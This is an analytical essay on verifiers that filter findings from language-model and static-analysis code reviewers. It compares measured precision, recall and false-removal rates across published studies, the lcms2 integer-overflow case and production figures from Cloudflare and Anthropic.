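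The right threshold depends on who reads the output. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in the reviewer they shipped because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They preferred higher recall for automated checks during the training of code-writing models, where catching mistakes mattered more than avoiding false alarms. A verifier tuned for one of these uses would be a poor fit for the other.

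### Why many verifiers may not add findings

A model that reads code closely enough to check a finding may also detect other defects, and forbidding it to report them seems wasteful.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives the main reason for letting a filter only remove findings. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, has one set of agents search its code and a separate validator try to disprove what they find. The validator cannot file findings of its own. The company warns that an agent checking its own work will confidently confirm everything. If the validator could add a finding, that finding would reach the reader without an independent attempt to disprove it.

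The other argument is that a narrow task is easier. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a system in which Semgrep, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, proposes the findings and a language model only judges them. The paper attributes the system's improved precision to this division of labour. The model has to decide, for example, whether the code cleans a particular input before using it, rather than search the whole program for vulnerabilities.

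The experiment with Burp Suite shows both the benefit and the drawback of this restriction. Sun and colleagues also had GLM-4 examine all 200 cases without the scanner. It flagged all 87 vulnerabilities, including 17 that the scanner had missed, but it also flagged 96 of the 113 harmless cases. As a verifier, GLM-4 could not report the 17 missed vulnerabilities. Allowing it to add findings would also have let in some of the 96 false alarms.

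The 100-finding example, in which the reviewers missed ten defects, gives rough numbers for this choice. If the verifier may add findings and reports ten, three true and seven false, recall rises from 72% to 78%, precision falls from 66.7% to 61%, and F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.68. If those ten findings instead go to another verifier with the same *s* and *f*, about three true and two false ones remain. Recall is then 77%, precision 66% and F1 0.71. This suggests letting a verifier propose findings but not approve its own, at least where the extra calls are affordable.

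Adding "and report anything the reviewers missed" to the verifier's instructions may not help much. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a comparable task in medicine, in which models check consultation notes against the transcripts. They paired correct notes with copies containing one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something left out.

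The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Spotting missing findings in a code review is probably harder, because no transcript lists the defects.

Cloudflare's system tries to find missed defects before the filter runs. It divides each project into combinations of code area and attack type, and starts new searches where coverage looks thin. In an earlier version, a single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. A better verifier could not have recovered the missing bugs, because it would have judged only the findings from that run.

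### Verifiers with wider powers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a second system, in which a coordinator agent has a much broader role. It receives reports from up to seven specialised reviewers, merges duplicates, moves findings between categories, judges their severity and drops those it considers false or trivial. It reads the source code when it is unsure. It then decides whether to approve the change.

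In that system, any critical finding blocks the change, while a change with nothing worse than suggestions is approved. If the coordinator downgrades a critical finding to a suggestion, the code can go through as if the finding had been removed, but the developer can still read the finding and object. That is a considerable advantage when the coordinator is wrong, though it also gives the developer more to read.

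Severity scores may well move mostly downward. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal reports that opposing agents lowered the score in eight of nine measured cases. Reviewers tend to exaggerate, so most of these changes may have been right, but the count alone doesn't show whether the agents were correcting exaggeration or doubting too much.

Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested a design with explicit rules for lowering and raising the severity of findings. An agent attacks practice web applications and reports what it finds. Fixed rules in ordinary code may lower a finding's severity or mark it as false, but can't raise its severity or restore it. A model acting as verifier may raise a severity that the rules have capped, but only if it quotes the captured evidence word for word. In the experiment, no verifier tried to raise a severity without a quotation, so the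 quotation requirement never blocked an attempt.

Letting verifiers restore findings was more clearly useful. Over 40 runs, simple text-matching rules wrongly marked five true findings as false, and verifiers restored three of them. Runs without a verifier never recovered findings lost this way. Each filter in a series multiplies recall by its *s*, so it makes sense to let a later stage undo an earlier one's mistakes.

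### The lcms2 overflow

A group of verifiers can dismiss a true finding for reasons that sound sensible, as the agents in *Refute-or-Promote* did when they rejected the overflow in lcms2. This library converts colours between devices such as cameras, screens and printers. It reads colour profiles, small files that often contain a table of colour values. The table is a grid with one dimension for each colour channel, and a function called `CubeSize` multiplies the dimensions to count the entries.

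The function kept the result in a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. Anything larger wraps around and starts again from zero. The function checked for this only after each multiplication, when the number might already have wrapped to a small, harmless-looking value.

Agarwal (2026), in *A 992-Byte PDF That Crashes Poppler*, describes a 61 × 7 × 161 × 245 × 255 grid with 4,294,968,825 entries, for which `CubeSize` returns 1,529. The library then allocates 9,174 bytes for the table. When it later looks up a colour, it uses the real dimensions, reads far past the end of the table, and crashes.

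The agents' verdict was "DO NOT FILE" because they thought the crash required a 174-megabyte file and saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver one. A profile must contain as many table entries as the wrapped number requires, so the agents had probably considered dimensions that wrap to a large number.

The maintainer had reasoned similarly three years earlier. A change from April 2023 added a partial check with the note "Overflow here is harmless". According to the note, the library might try to reserve a large block of memory but would release it at once because the file was too short. Agarwal points out that this is true when the wrapped number is large but not when it is small.

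The agent that found the 4.8-kilobyte trigger was assigned to search the possible dimensions for a combination that made the attack practical. Five dimensions of up to 255 each allow about a trillion combinations, so rereading the function was unlikely to reveal the right one. Recovering the finding also depended on Agarwal overriding the agents' verdict, because the protocol didn't require anyone to return to a rejected finding.

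A 992-byte PDF containing such a profile crashed Poppler, a widely used library for displaying PDFs, and several programs on a standard Ubuntu system. The 4,819-byte profile crashed Java programs on Linux and Windows. The maintainer had already corrected the code in February and March 2026 but had not released a new version.

Agarwal filed a private advisory on 13 April. The maintainer, who had complained that month about "continuous spam reports" from people using AI, closed it four days later without discussing it. Agarwal then published the details and asked for a CVE number on a public security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026).

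The flaw quickly received a CVE number. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-41254 Detail* (2026), dates from 18 April. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-41254*, the Linux distribution has since shipped repaired versions of lcms2, so a finding that every agent had dismissed led to security updates.

The agents were partly right. They rejected the finding on the grounds that nobody could exploit the overflow, which is partly a judgement about severity. A verifier that reported separately whether the calculation is wrong and whether an attacker can use it could have kept the finding with a low severity. A maintainer might then have fixed the arithmetic without waiting for anyone to find the smaller file.

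### Limiting false removals

A true finding that the verifier discards is a *false removal*. It can cause reviewers to miss other defects too. In *Refute-or-Promote*, reviewers in later rounds see which candidates failed and avoid similar ones. Cloudflare likewise uses validation failures to rewrite the instructions for later searches. If the verifier was wrong, reviewers may overlook a whole class of real defects, and recall would then fall by more than the factor *s*.

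Merging reports can also make the filter remove more true findings. Burp Suite groups related reports into alerts, and Sun and colleagues first had models give one verdict per alert. No configuration removed more than 9 of the 21 false reports, and those that removed 9 kept at most 45 of the 70 true ones. When GLM-4 judged each report separately, with ordinary instructions, it removed 10 false reports and kept 48 true ones. This small improvement came from no longer having to keep or remove true and false reports together.

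**An undecided class.** Cloudflare puts findings that look plausible but still need someone to reproduce them in a class called "needs repro". This helps if the findings marked undecided are true more often than the others the verifier would drop. In the 100-finding example, the verifier drops 4 true findings and 42 false ones. If it marks ten of these as undecided instead, and three of the ten are true, a person can recover three defects by checking ten findings. Ten chosen at random from the dropped findings would include about one true finding. Cloudflare does not report how many defects its class saves.

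*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related remedy in security monitoring. Agents investigated 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a company network and either dismissed each one or passed it to a human analyst. The attack accounted for 225 of the alerts, and five common ways of organising an agent each missed at least 40.4% of those 225.

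The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. The agents also investigated no harder before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissed alert might never be checked again. A code verifier makes the same mistake if it searches for a faulty function's callers, finds none, and concludes that the function never runs.

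The researchers then built AIDA, a system that demands stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it in a separate context, and a judge decides or sends the case back for more evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Since 18.0% of all alerts belonged to the attack, most of the extra alerts were worth reading.

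These figures are less impressive than they look, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts. Passing on everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The judge still seems to have helped, since it corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones. On a smaller set of alerts, removing it lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895. It is an open question whether the design would work as well on findings about code.

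**A second look at unanimous rejections.** Agarwal proposes an agent that would start without the earlier discussion and argue for any finding that all the others had rejected, but leaves testing it to future work. The proposal looks unpromising if the agent merely gives another opinion, because few of the rejected findings are true (4 of 46 in the example). A second verifier with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and with errors independent of the first, would restore 3.6 true findings and 12.6 false ones. Overall recall would return to 79%, but precision would drop from 66.7% to 56%.

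If the second verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it will restore even fewer true findings. The agent that rescued the lcms2 finding avoided this problem because it had a different job and returned a small file, which gave the other agents new evidence. Another reading of the same function would probably have led to another rejection.

A dropped finding also needs a way back into the pipeline. In one failure that Moutesidis describes, the system had given a serious finding too low a severity, and the agent submitted it again with the missing proof. The new version had the same type, address and title, so the step that removes duplicates discarded it. The log recorded a duplicate, which looked normal. Moutesidis changed the rule so that a repeated claim with new evidence gets through.

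A team can estimate *s*, the share of reported true findings that the verifier keeps, by picking some of the dropped findings at random and having someone check whether they are true. Cloudflare declines to state how many bugs its system misses, because nobody has a list of all the bugs in a codebase. That is a good reason not to claim a figure for recall, but *s* depends only on the findings that reviewers reported. If the verifier keeps 36 true findings, and an audit of half of the 46 dropped ones turns up two more, a reasonable estimate is that it dropped four true ones and that *s* is about 0.9.

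Small audits are easy to misread. Someone who checks 15 of the 46 dropped findings at random has a 19% chance of seeing none of the four true ones. As a rule of thumb, when *n* randomly chosen findings all turn out false, the share of true findings in the pile could still be as high as 3/*n*. If 100 findings from a pile of 1,000 all turn out false, the pile could still contain up to about 30 real defects. Checking those 100 properly could take a team like curl's months.

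Moutesidis audited every dropped finding instead of a sample. A model judged all 561 findings from the 40 runs without knowing which ones the system had rejected. In the ten runs with both the verifier and the rules, the system kept 76 of 81 true findings, or 93.8%. The target, set in advance, was to show with 95% confidence that the system keeps at least 90% of true findings. The sample of 81 was too small to show this, as the lower confidence limit was 87.5%. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the agents, and a human check was still to come.

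The audit also helped identify the cause of one wrong rejection. In one run, the agent had taken over another user's account, but the verifier rejected the finding for lack of evidence. A privacy step had blacked out the part of the record that identified the user, so the verifier's input no longer contained the quotation it required.

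## Controlled measurements of how well verifiers separate true findings from false ones

To measure both *s* and *f*, researchers need a set of findings already known to be true or false, with some of each. Otherwise, a verifier that gives every finding the same verdict could look perfect.

A single score can hide either failure. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on 433 alarms, 328 of them false, from a bug-finding program at the Chinese technology company Tencent. LineVul, an older trained model, rejected every alarm, including the 105 that were real bugs. Its accuracy was still 76%, higher than that of any language model working from a prompt alone.

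### Simpler ways to shorten a list

A verifier should also be compared with ways of shortening a list that take less computation. In the web-shop example, three of the four findings the verifier kept were true, whereas four picked at random would have included 1.6 true ones on average. The two-reviewer vote kept three findings, two of which were true.

A team could also sort the findings by the reviewers' stated confidence and keep the top four, which requires no further model calls. It could instead send each finding back to the model that wrote it and ask again. If that works as well as a specially built verifier, the benefit comes from asking twice. These comparisons are fairest when every method keeps the same number of findings, because a method that keeps fewer usually looks more precise.

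None of the studies below made all four comparisons, but their published counts often provide enough information to calculate what random removal would have done.

### What a verdict without evidence is worth

*Fix One, Miss Another* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Reaper, a system that looks for database bugs similar to ones developers have already fixed. For example, CockroachDB's developers had corrected `make_date`, a function that builds a date, to reject invalid years. Reaper took the test for that fix, swapped in the related function `make_timestamp`, and asked for the 15th day of the 13th month of 2013. The database returned 15 January 2014 instead of reporting an error.

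A swapped test often gives a different result because the two functions do different things, so a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decides which differences are bugs. Rong and colleagues tested this step on 49 candidates that humans had labeled, 18 as bugs and 31 as harmless. They began with a model that saw only the new test's output, then added information and checks one at a time.

| What the model works with | Bugs kept (of 18) | Harmless kept (of 31) | *s* | *f* | Precision |
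|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the new test only | 13 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 38.2% |
| Also the output of the old test | 17 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 48.6% |
| Also a check for the same kind of failure | 16 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 61.5% |
| Also a check that the old requirement applies | 16 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 69.6% |
| Also a check that the output breaks it | 16 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 80.0% |

In the first row, the model kept 72% of the bugs but also 68% of the harmless candidates. Of the 34 candidates it kept, 13 were bugs, while a random 34 would have included 12.5 on average. Its precision was 38.2%, compared with 36.7% with no filter.

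Adding the old test's output kept four more bugs and removed three more harmless candidates. The last three rows each add one question: whether the new test fails in the same way as the old one, whether the requirement behind the old repair applies to the new function, and whether the output breaks that requirement. Reaper reports a bug only if all three answers are yes. In the date example, the requirement that impossible dates cause an error applies to both functions, and the returned date breaks it.

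The second and third questions together removed six harmless candidates and no bugs. Six candidates picked at random from the 26 left before the second question would all have been harmless only about once in 1,100 tries, so these questions clearly helped the model tell bugs from harmless candidates. The reason is less clear, because each question added both new information and another model call, and Rong and colleagues did not test extra calls without the information.

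The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for the final *s* runs from about 67% to 97%, and for *f* from about 5% to 29%. The researchers built the set to compare methods, not to estimate Reaper's precision in use. The model judged the output of tests that had already run, which is firmer evidence than a reviewer's written claim.

### Alerts from rule-based tools

Two studies from January 2026 measured how well models filter alerts from static analysis tools. False alerts from these tools have different causes than false findings from language models. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a visitor's text in a table under one key and a fixed text under another, then retrieves the fixed text and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both warn that the visitor could inject a command, because they detect that the visitor's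 text went into the table and that something came out, but don't track the keys.

Alerts from such a tool are probably easier to filter than findings written by a language model. The tool applies the same rule everywhere and reports a problem whenever it can't rule one out, so a verifier can refute many false alerts by following one value through the code. Each alert contains only a rule and a line, with no supporting argument. When a language model reports a false finding, a model, perhaps the same one used as the verifier, has already read the code and judged the defect to be real. The verifier may also have to read a page of prose defending the finding.

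A vote among rule-based tools wouldn't solve the problem, because the tools make many of the same mistakes. In Xiong and Zhang's main test, four tools flagged 1,303 harmless programs between them, and the same three tools all flagged 710 of these.

At Tencent, the ground truth came from the company's ordinary review process. Developers checked each alarm, and a second reviewer checked the result. This took about ten minutes per alarm in each round. Du and colleagues tested four language models, and the results for Claude Opus 4 show the range:

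| What Claude Opus 4 received | *s* | *f* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 0.83 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Examples of true and false alarms | 0.74 | 0.28 | 46% |
| The functions around the alarm (a method called LLM4SA) | 0.72 | 0.11 | 68% |
| Conditions along the path to the alarm (LLM4PFA) | 0.88 | 0.06 | 83% |

The basic prompt did little better than chance, much like the first row of the Reaper test. It kept about 87 of the 105 bugs, while a random selection of the same number of alarms would have included about 80. Each verdict was the majority of three calls to the same model, so voting didn't make up for the lack of evidence.

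In LLM4PFA, static analysis first works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the line with the alarm. The model then looks up the relevant code and judges whether those conditions can all be true together. With the four models, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Some of the researchers who ran this test had also developed LLM4PFA, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat it. The alarms that every method misjudged were in unusually long functions, with many more conditions than average.

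Xiong and Zhang compared a single prompt with an agent that can search the code and open files. Their most careful test used 50 CodeQL alerts on five C and C++ projects. They selected the projects for bugs that developers fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the fixes. Two raters labelled 28 alerts true and 22 false. They agreed on 43 at first and settled the rest by discussion.

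With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 26 of the 28 true alerts and 14 of the 22 false ones. With an agent program called SWE-agent, the same model kept 27 true alerts and one false one. When the single prompt included every file that the agent had opened in its successful runs, the model kept 27 true alerts but still kept 14 false ones.

So having the right files was not enough. An agent can also search within a file to narrow down what it has to read. When Xiong and Zhang stopped the agent from working over several turns, *f* rose from 0.05 to 0.59. When they stopped it from opening other files, it left 16 of the 50 alerts undecided.

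The false alerts in this sample may have been unusually easy to refute, though. At least 12 of the 22 came from a single rule, which warns that a variable is never used. An agent can refute such a warning just by searching for the variable's name and finding a later use. A reviewer's claim about permissions or timing can rarely be checked so simply.

The study's other results are a warning against looking only at the false alerts that a filter removes. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, the same agent reduced the share of harmless programs with an alert from 98.3% to 6.3%. It also rejected 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. The losses were very uneven:

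- For SQL injection and command injection, where outside data has to reach a dangerous operation, the agent lost 1% and 2% of the real vulnerabilities.
- For weak encryption and weak hashing, it lost 77% and 85%. It often dismissed these alerts as mere advice about good practice or assumed protections that did not exist.

On alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 with an agent program called OpenHands removed the largest share of false alerts, 93%. In the 48 runs that finished, it removed 28 of 30 false alerts but also 12 of 18 true ones. Precision doubled from 37.5% to 75%. One of the researchers had labelled nearly all of these alerts alone.

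Access to more code did not help every model. On the OWASP programs, DeepSeek Chat correctly judged 145 cases harmless from a single prompt but called all of them "vulnerable" when run as an agent. It had shifted from checking the alert to looking for anything wrong with the program, such as a missing cookie setting or an error message that revealed too much. Some of these complaints may have been valid, but they didn't make the original alert true. A verifier that returns "keep" should therefore have to show that the evidence supports the finding it received.

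### Findings written by language models

*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) compares a separate verifier with a second look by the reviewer, which the other studies do not do. The reviewer was gpt-5.6, a much newer model than those in the alert studies, and the test set was AACR-Bench, a collection of pull requests with expert-verified defects.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False alarms per pull request |
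|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's first judgement | 72% | 58% | 2.14 |
| The reviewer reconsiders | 70% | 59% | 2.39 |
| A separate verification call | 73% | 55% | 1.92 |
| CIVER | 77% | 57% | 1.65 |

Reconsidering made the list slightly worse. The separate call removed about 10% of the false alarms and 5% of the true findings, which is a poor return on reading everything again. (Song and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions of these methods, so the published originals might do better.)

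CIVER is a small trained network based on the idea that a true finding should become false when the defect is repaired but stay true when unrelated code changes. If a reviewer reports a missing null pointer check, adding that check should make the report false, while editing another function should not. CIVER scores a finding on the original code, on a repaired version, on a version with an unrelated change, and on a version that behaves the same but has different variable names or line numbers. Training rewards the network when the score falls after the repair and stays the same after the other changes.

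The improvement on AACR-Bench is modest, and one published figure casts some doubt on it. CIVER's output averages 6.0 comments per pull request. If 1.65 of them are false alarms, precision is 72.5%, hardly better than the reviewer's own. The other methods' comment counts are consistent with their reported precision. CIVER also drops near-duplicates, so its comments may have been counted at a later step than the one where precision was measured.

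On SWE-Review-Bench, which pairs faulty code with repaired versions, CIVER's published recall and rejection rates correspond to an *s* of 0.73 and an *f* of 0.29. A plain classifier trained for comparison had an *s* of 0.85 and an *f* of 0.38, so it separated the two groups about as well but accepted more of both. CIVER was slightly better at picking the faulty version out of a pair, with 88% correct against 85%, though the paper's figures for this task range from 77% in the abstract to 89% in one of the tables.

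Song and colleagues also measured how findings affect a coding agent that acts on them. Without a review, the agent solved 61% of 121 programming issues. Correct findings raised this to 93%, while false ones lowered it to 53%. False findings can therefore lead to worse code as well as wasted time when another model acts on them.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, tried to prevent false findings earlier in the process. Their system looks for broken access control, where a web application lets a user see or do something reserved for others. It lists the application's routes (the addresses that accept requests, such as one that returns an invoice) and assigns an agent to each. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, for example that only the owner of an invoice can read it. It then looks for the code that enforces this guarantee, and reports a finding only if it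 can describe a request that would get around that code.

The researchers call this step falsification. The agent that reads the route also does the falsifying, so there is no separate verifier call. The test covered 30 published vulnerabilities in 25 applications, and the model was MiniMax-2.5. Three versions of the system gave these results:

- A single agent that explored each application freely made 6 reports on average, with a precision of 73.6%, and found 3 of the 30 vulnerabilities.
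- One agent per route, without falsification, made 119 reports with a precision of 40.5% and found 18.
- One agent per route, with falsification, made 77 reports with a precision of 50.8% and found 19.

The free explorer had the highest precision but missed 27 vulnerabilities. Falsification cut the reports by a third, and the difference of one vulnerability is within the normal variation between runs. Removing a random third of the reports would have reduced the 18 vulnerabilities to about 12, assuming one report for each. When the researchers ran the full system on the repaired code, it did not report 17 of its 19 vulnerabilities.

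The gain in precision is much less certain because another model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which reports were true. A security researcher on the team then judged 100 of the same reports without seeing the model's decisions. On the 73 reports that both treated as claims about access control, the model confirmed 50% of those written with falsification and 43% of the others, while the researcher confirmed 42% and 43%.

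The conclusion depends on whether the model or the human judges the reports. Based on the model's overall precision figures, falsification was roughly equivalent to a filter with an *s* of 0.81 and an *f* of 0.54. Based on the human's rates, *s* was about 0.63 and *f* about 0.66, no better than random removal. These equivalents are rough because each version wrote its own list of reports, and 73 reports are too few to determine which result is right. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the human check did not reproduce the gain.

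A confidence cut-off would not have been much use here, because the system gave most of its reports the highest confidence.

### Two company systems from 2025

Two earlier review systems used models that are now old, but their makers published results with and without a filtering model. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at ByteDance. One model checks code changes against 219 rules, and a second model, the filter, accepts or rejects each resulting comment. ByteDance trained both models for their tasks. It added the filter after further training had failed to stop the first model from inventing problems.

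On 1,397 cases, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. By the odds rule, this corresponds to an *s* of 0.87 and an *f* of about 0.61, so the filter separated true findings from false ones only weakly. A language model again supplied the labels. ByteDance accepted the lower recall because its developers tended to ignore all comments when there were too many. It also trained the filter to give its verdict before its reasons, the opposite of what *RTLReviewBench* recommends. This makes the filter fast because the software can act on the first word.

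*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for the Chinese video company Kuaishou on code changes that had caused real losses. Several reviewers scored their own comments, and the system discarded those with low scores. It then dropped comments that only one reviewer had made. Finally, a validator read the code again and rescored the remaining comments. The experiment therefore measured what a verifier adds after a confidence cut-off and a vote have already filtered the comments. In the main runs, one model played every role.

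The results depended heavily on the model:

- With Llama 3.1 405B, the validator doubled precision from 12.2% to 24.6%, but the share of serious bugs found fell from 31.1% to 20.0%.
- With Qwen2 72B, the share of bugs found fell from 40.0% to 26.7%, while precision barely moved, from 8.8% to 9.4%. Deleting a third of the comments at random would have done about as well.
- With Mistral Large, the validator lost no serious bugs and raised precision from 8.9% to 12.9%.

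Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have covered only 45 code changes, so each bug moves the result by more than two points. Still, the same instructions produced a useful filter with one model and an almost worthless one with another. A team that changes its verifier's model should measure both rates again.

### Stricter thresholds

These figures all describe a verifier at one setting. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, show the effect of changing the setting. They worked at Google on filtering patches (proposed repairs), so their rates don't carry over to findings about defects. Their validator gives a yes or no and a confidence score derived from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

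The system let through 28% of the bad patches when it accepted every patch that got a "yes", 13% when it accepted only patches with scores in the top quarter, and 4% when it accepted only those in the top tenth. The success rate of the patches developers would see was 14% with ordinary build checks and tests alone, and rose to 16%, 21% and 29% respectively at these three settings.

The share of bugs that the system repaired per attempt fell by 2, 4 and 7 percentage points. The repair agent fixed only about 11% of bugs per attempt to begin with, so the strictest setting discarded more than half of the successful repairs.

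Another version of the validator approved 64% of the bad patches, and its yes-or-no verdicts did not improve the success rate. But accepting only the top tenth by confidence score let through 6% of the bad patches and raised the success rate to 22%. A verifier that seems merely to agree may therefore still rank findings usefully, and measuring *s* and *f* at several thresholds would show whether it does.

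### The results side by side

In the first three rows of the table, recall is the share of true candidates or alerts that the filter kept, so it starts at 100%. For CIVER, "before" is the reviewer's first judgement. In the last three rows, recall is the share of known defects that the whole system reported.

| Study | Input to the filter | Source of labels | Precision before and after | Recall before and after | Separate models? |
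|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues (Reaper) | Results of database tests | People | 36.7% → 80.0% | 100% → 88.9% | No, one model throughout |
| Du and colleagues (LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4) | Static analysis alarms at Tencent | Two rounds of company review | 24% → 83% | 100% → 88% | Yes, the alarms came from a rule-based tool |
| Xiong and Zhang (SWE-agent, C and C++ alerts) | CodeQL alerts | Two raters | 56% → 96% | 100% → 96% | Yes, the alerts came from a rule-based tool |
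| Song and colleagues (CIVER, AACR-Bench) | A model's review findings | Experts | 72% → 77% | 58% → 57% | Yes, a small trained verifier |
| Duarte and colleagues (ABSENTIA) | Possible access-control flaws | A model for precision, published vulnerabilities for recall | 40.5% → 50.8% | 60% → 63% | No, and no separate call |
| Sun and colleagues (BitsAI-CR) | A model's review comments | A model | 57.0% → 65.6% | 45.5% → 39.8% | Yes, two trained models |
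| Lu and colleagues (Kuaishou, Llama 3.1 405B) | Comments that had passed a vote | Company fault reports | 12.2% → 24.6% | 31.1% → 20.0% | No, one model in every role |

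## What production figures show, and who decides that a finding is true

Companies that run verifiers every day have far more findings to count than most experiments do, but they rarely have ground truth. Instead, they use easier counts, such as the number of findings that the verifier rejected, that engineers objected to, or that somebody acted on. All of these figures can improve while the share of true findings stays the same or falls.

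### Cloudflare's rejection rate

To validate a finding, Cloudflare's vulnerability search first uses ordinary code to check that the files and paths named in the finding exist, then has an isolated agent try to disprove it. By June 2026, the search agents had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 passed validation.

The other 8,742 include duplicates, findings that a person still had to reproduce, and findings that Cloudflare handled elsewhere, so the validator did not judge them all false. The surviving findings joined those from another search system in a central pool of 13,841. A different model then merged 5,442 duplicates, nearly five times the 1,154 findings it set aside because they concerned the wrong repository or posed little risk. This left 7,245 for the engineering teams.

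Cloudflare aims mainly to keep the number of unconfirmed findings that reach people as close to zero as possible, instead of estimating how many bugs it misses. A validator that confirmed every finding would also meet this goal.

The same problem affects Cloudflare's most striking figure. The validator used to reject 40% of candidates and now rejects 11%. Cloudflare credits the agents that map out each project before the search begins and so give the reviewers better context. That is plausible, since a reviewer who knows how a program is used should make fewer false reports. But a validator that had become more agreeable would also reject less. Here are two invented ways to get from 40% to 11%, each with 100 candidates:

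| | True candidates | *s* | *f* | Rejected | Precision of the kept list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 40 | 75% |
| After, with better reviewers | 98 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 11 | 99% |
| After, with a more agreeable validator | 50 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 11 | 54% |

The engineering teams would notice the difference, but the rejection rate would not reflect it. The real change could also be a mix of the two.

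Some evidence suggests that the validator does not simply agree with every finding. Cloudflare requires a working test for each confirmed finding, which is harder to produce than a favourable opinion. The second model also set aside only 14% of the distinct findings in the central pool, though that is again a model's verdict, and the pool included findings from elsewhere. A direct check would run the old and new versions of the validator on the same candidates, with known answers. Cloudflare does test new prompts on a repository reserved for that purpose, but it measures how much of the code and how many types of attack the search covers.

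### Anthropic's missing objections

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the company's review service in March 2026, gives figures from several months of internal use. In the service, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a verification step filters the results. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service reported findings on 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

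This doesn't mean that more than 99% were correct. A false finding enters the count only if an engineer reads it, recognises that it is false and takes the trouble to mark it. If engineers never mark true findings as incorrect, then

share marked incorrect = share of findings that are false × share of false findings that engineers mark

Suppose engineers mark 1% of findings as false. If they mark every false finding, 1% of findings are false. If they mark one false finding in ten, 10% are false, and if they mark one in fifty, half are. Anthropic's announcement does not give the fraction of false findings that engineers mark, so we can't calculate the precision from the share marked alone.

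A false finding is especially likely to go unmarked when complying with it is easier than refuting it. In the web-shop example, finding 7 wrongly claimed that the loop had used up the rows before the function calculated the average. A programmer could refute this by looking up what `db.query` returns, or comply by adding a line that copies the rows into a list. The extra line is harmless and resolves the comment, so nobody records a false alarm.

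In the version that customers use, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic's documentation asks users to press thumbs-down if the finding was "wrong or noisy", so a true but trivial finding can get the same mark as a false one. Users can also close a comment without rating it or changing any code. No rating may mean that the user agreed, didn't care or never read the comment. The figure would be more informative with the number of thumbs-up ratings, because 5 objections and 500 approvals suggest better findings than 5 objections, 5 approvals and a thousand unrated comments.

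Still, the figure is some evidence that engineers were getting fewer false reports than curl did in 2025, since more of them would probably have complained otherwise.

### Fewer reverts on the Claude Code team

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, October 2026) describes the process for one of Anthropic's products, a coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a new session. Once the pull request is open, several agents search for bugs, verifiers vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. An open finding from this review or from a separate security review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

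From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted (undid after merging) fell by more than 40%. The team also tracks incidents, because a review process that saves reading time doesn't help if people spend that time on repairs.

Reverts are a better sign of quality than silence, since somebody had to notice a problem and act on it. But they measure the defects that got past the whole process, including tests, security review and human approvals. A reviewer with many false alarms could also reduce reverts if it caught more real bugs. The fall is also in the share of pull requests reverted, rather than the number. If the number of pull requests had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. An influx of small, safe changes could lower the share without any improvement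 in the review.

The team has a more direct test of its reviewer. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process (paddo, 2026), reports that every past incident becomes a test case, and that the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that does not raise the score. The correct answers in this test don't depend on the verifier. However, every incident is a real defect, so the test can only measure how many defects the reviewer catches, not how many false alarms it raises.

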